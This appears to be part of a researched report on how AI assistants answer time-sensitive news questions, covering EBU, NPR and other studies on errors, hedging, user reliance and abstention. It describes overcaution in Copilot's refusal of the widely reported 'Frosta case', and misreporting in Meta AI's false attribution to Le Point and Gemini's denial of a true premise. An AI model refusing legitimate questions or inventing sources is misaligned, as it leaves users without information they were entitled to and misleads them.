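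The assistants did worst on facts that were still changing or had recently changed. Excluding sourcing issues, 47 percent of replies about the Myanmar death toll had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A question about a death toll suits a dated answer, such as "Officials had confirmed this many deaths by Tuesday evening".

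Some replies denied the premise of the question. When a Portuguese broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested that the user might have got it from science-fiction films. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists this error as a failure of logic.

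The EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and no follow-up on the same scale seems to have appeared. The tests used ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The percentages therefore describe assistants from 2025 and are a poor guide to how often current ones are wrong or refuse.

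### Chatbots compared with search engines

A newer test compares chatbots with search engines, which many people would use if a chatbot declined to answer. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025 and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access and to four search engines.

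NPR judged each chatbot reply on whether it began with an accurate answer or challenged the false premise, whether it analysed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. It classed a reply that met all three conditions as a debunk, one that met none as a complete failure, and anything in between as "muddled".

The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them at all in 12 of 180 replies (7 percent), according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The remaining replies, a little under a fifth, were muddled. NPR counted a search engine's results as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood, which happened in 18 of 120 cases (15 percent). The AI summaries that some search engines place above their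 links did worse than the links.

The gap may be wider in practice, because a results page passed if it had one relevant link that didn't simply repeat the falsehood. A user might never open that link. But the test covered only 15 narratives, so a few of them could shift the percentages noticeably. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" replies contained useful context and links.

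The NPR result does not show an improvement on NewsGuard's 28 percent in January, because NPR used no malicious prompts and tested only the six most popular chatbots. NPR's scoring also has no separate category for abstention. A reply that said only "I can't confirm that" would meet none of the three conditions, so it would count as a complete failure, just like a reply that repeated the propaganda as fact.

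### How people respond to stated doubt

One reply in the NPR test shows how a hedge can fail. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The assistant did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than none but doubted that they help much if readers must first scroll through the false story.

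The wording of a hedge matters as well as its position. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. The last two columns apply those rates to the finance minister example, where there is an 83 percent chance that A is still in office.

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on it | Of 100 users, act on a right name | Of 100 users, act on a wrong name |
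|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% | 3 | 1 |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% | 13 | 3 |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% | 43 | 9 |
| "It's most likely" | 84% | 70 | 14 |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% | 80 | 16 |

"I'm not sure, maybe it's A" gives a name, but if only 4 percent of users rely on it, it has nearly the same effect as an abstention. A developer who replaced every "I don't know" with this phrase would lower the measured abstention rate without helping many people. Whether strong doubt is desirable depends on the penalty. At *c* = 3, acting on the name gains a user 0.32 points on average, so users lose most of the benefit when the answer is phrased this way, while at *c* = 9 acting on it loses 0.70 points on average and the phrasing prevents most of that loss.

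The percentages rise in steps of 4, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the differences between similar phrases may be due to chance. Users who don't rely on an answer may still use it, for example by searching for A's name to check whether A is in office.

Lower reliance is useful only if people become more suspicious of wrong answers than of right ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) as evidence that this can happen. People relied less on a model's wrong answers when it said "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal version, like "there is uncertainty, but...", was less effective. On this evidence, an assistant should say that it is unsure whether A is still minister, rather than that someone else may now hold the post.

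Villavicencio and colleagues then tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty helps. They randomly assigned 192 people to four groups, each with a different display, and gave each person eight difficult medical questions. Everyone saw the same prepared replies from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong, and could check them by searching the web or opening links.

| Display | Effect compared with no uncertainty display |
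|---|---|
| One uncertainty score for the whole reply | Less confidence in their own answers; no more agreement with the model |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | The same, and fewer web searches and link checks |
| Shading on the doubtful words | More agreement with the model |

No display reliably improved people's accuracy. With about 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The questions were also hard for anyone without medical training, and the model's uncertainty estimates were often too low when it was wrong.

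The fall in outside checking is the more troubling result for time-sensitive questions. Users who see doubt described in detail may feel that someone has already checked. The questions were medical and had fixed answers, but if the same happens with news, a detailed explanation of why A may have left office could make users less likely to visit the ministry's website. None of the three experiments compared a hedge with a dated answer, so the assumption that users notice "as of January 2026" and act on it remains untested.

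### What people do after an abstention

A user who gets no answer can search the web, rephrase the question, try another assistant or give up. Nobody appears to have measured how often people do each of these.

The closest evidence comes from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), which studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's reply and the user's next message in real conversations. Most of the assistants were versions of ChatGPT. A language model sorted the messages that responded to a checkable claim or recommendation by whether the user accepted it, checked it ("What is your source?") or challenged it ("The notice says Monday"). Users checked or challenged it in 28.7 percent of these messages.

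When assistants stated uncertainty, users did slightly more checking relative to challenging, most clearly when they wanted technical help. When users were looking for information, refusals were associated with more challenging relative to checking. So users who stay after a refusal seem more inclined to dispute it than to ask what it is based on. These are associations in existing conversations, and assistants may refuse mainly the kinds of request that lead to arguments anyway.

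The larger gap is the lack of data on users who left without responding. Biswas and Lin could include an assistant's reply only if the user wrote back, and the records contain no clicks or outside browsing. The data therefore omit anyone who read "I can't confirm that" and closed the app, whether they then found B's name on the ministry's website or believed a rumour.

Referring people to a source may help less than developers hope. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The rate could be higher after an abstention, since a user without an answer has more reason to click. Rephrasing may also be worth encouraging. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and try again usually produces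 a better reply, though he based this on experience, not measurement.

Whether abstaining is the right policy can depend on the missing figures. Suppose that of 100 people who get an abstention about the finance minister, 60 find the right name elsewhere, 5 accept a wrong one and 35 give up. At *c* = 3, the abstention is worth 0.60 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.45 points per person, ignoring the time they lose. Plainly naming A is worth less, 0.32 points, if users don't check the answer. If instead 20 people find the right name after an abstention, 15 accept a wrong one and 65 give up, the abstention is worth 0.20 − 3 × 0.15 = −0.25 points, and the plain answer is clearly better.

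A company that runs an assistant could replace these invented numbers with real ones. It could randomly give volunteers an abstention, a hedged answer or a dated answer to the same question, then ask them an hour later what they believe and where they learned it. The company would need to ask because the chat messages alone would not be enough to find this out.

### Silence, error and worse sources

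Publishers and fact-checkers have good reasons to prefer that an assistant decline a question rather than answer it wrongly. The EBU and BBC cite a survey in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, so many readers don't expect a chatbot to be wrong. In the same survey, 42 percent said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors, so an assistant's mistakes can also damage a publisher's credibility.

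An assistant that never declines can also be wrong more often than right. *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested eight AI search tools on identifying news articles. ChatGPT Search was the only one to answer all 200 queries. It was completely right on 28 percent and completely wrong on 57 percent, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). If a right answer earns one point and a partly right answer or a declined query earns zero, declining every query would have scored higher whenever a wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

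The case for declining to answer is stronger in the first hours of an event, when reliable reports are scarce. Abu-Fadel describes research by Wack and others in which models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76 percent of the rest. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact reports that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, identified a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as showing Tel Aviv during Iranian missile attacks, and mistook a fire near Glasgow's main railway station for a missile strike. "I can't tell where this was filmed" would have been a far better reply in both cases.

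Publishers also have a commercial interest here, because answers from assistants can keep readers away from their sites. The EBU and BBC mention that the *Financial Times* has lost 25 to 30 percent of its traffic from search. That interest doesn't make their evidence wrong, but a refusal that sends readers back to news sites harms publishers less than it does readers.

The opposing argument is that a person who gets no answer still needs one. By NPR's figures, someone who turned from a chatbot to a search engine would have been about twice as likely to find only the false story. The comparison is limited because it covers chatbots that mostly did answer, and a chatbot might do worse on the questions it would otherwise decline. It still shows that declining to answer is not automatically the safe choice, even on subjects where governments are spreading falsehoods.

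Publishers accept part of this argument. The EBU's toolkit lists refusing legitimate news questions as a failure, alongside an over-confident tone. In its main example, Copilot told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the "Frosta case" was off-limits. The case, about a doctor accused of abusing patients, was one of Norway's biggest news stories, and NRK had covered it heavily. Reliable reports were easy to find, so the refusal did not protect anyone from uncertain information.

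Much of the disagreement about declining disappears once the reason for it is clear. A BBC journalist who rated one Gemini reply complained that it failed to say "we don't know" and filled the gap with explanation. Nobody had the answer in that case, so saying so would have been accurate. When reliable reports exist, the assistant should find them and give their dates.

The hard cases fall between these two, when some reports exist but may be out of date. A link and a short warning may be enough for a voter who asks about a registration deadline, but someone who asks whether an evacuation order covers their street may not have time to look further. The assistant should give that person the latest official notice it can find, say first when it was issued, and tell them to follow any newer instruction from the emergency services.
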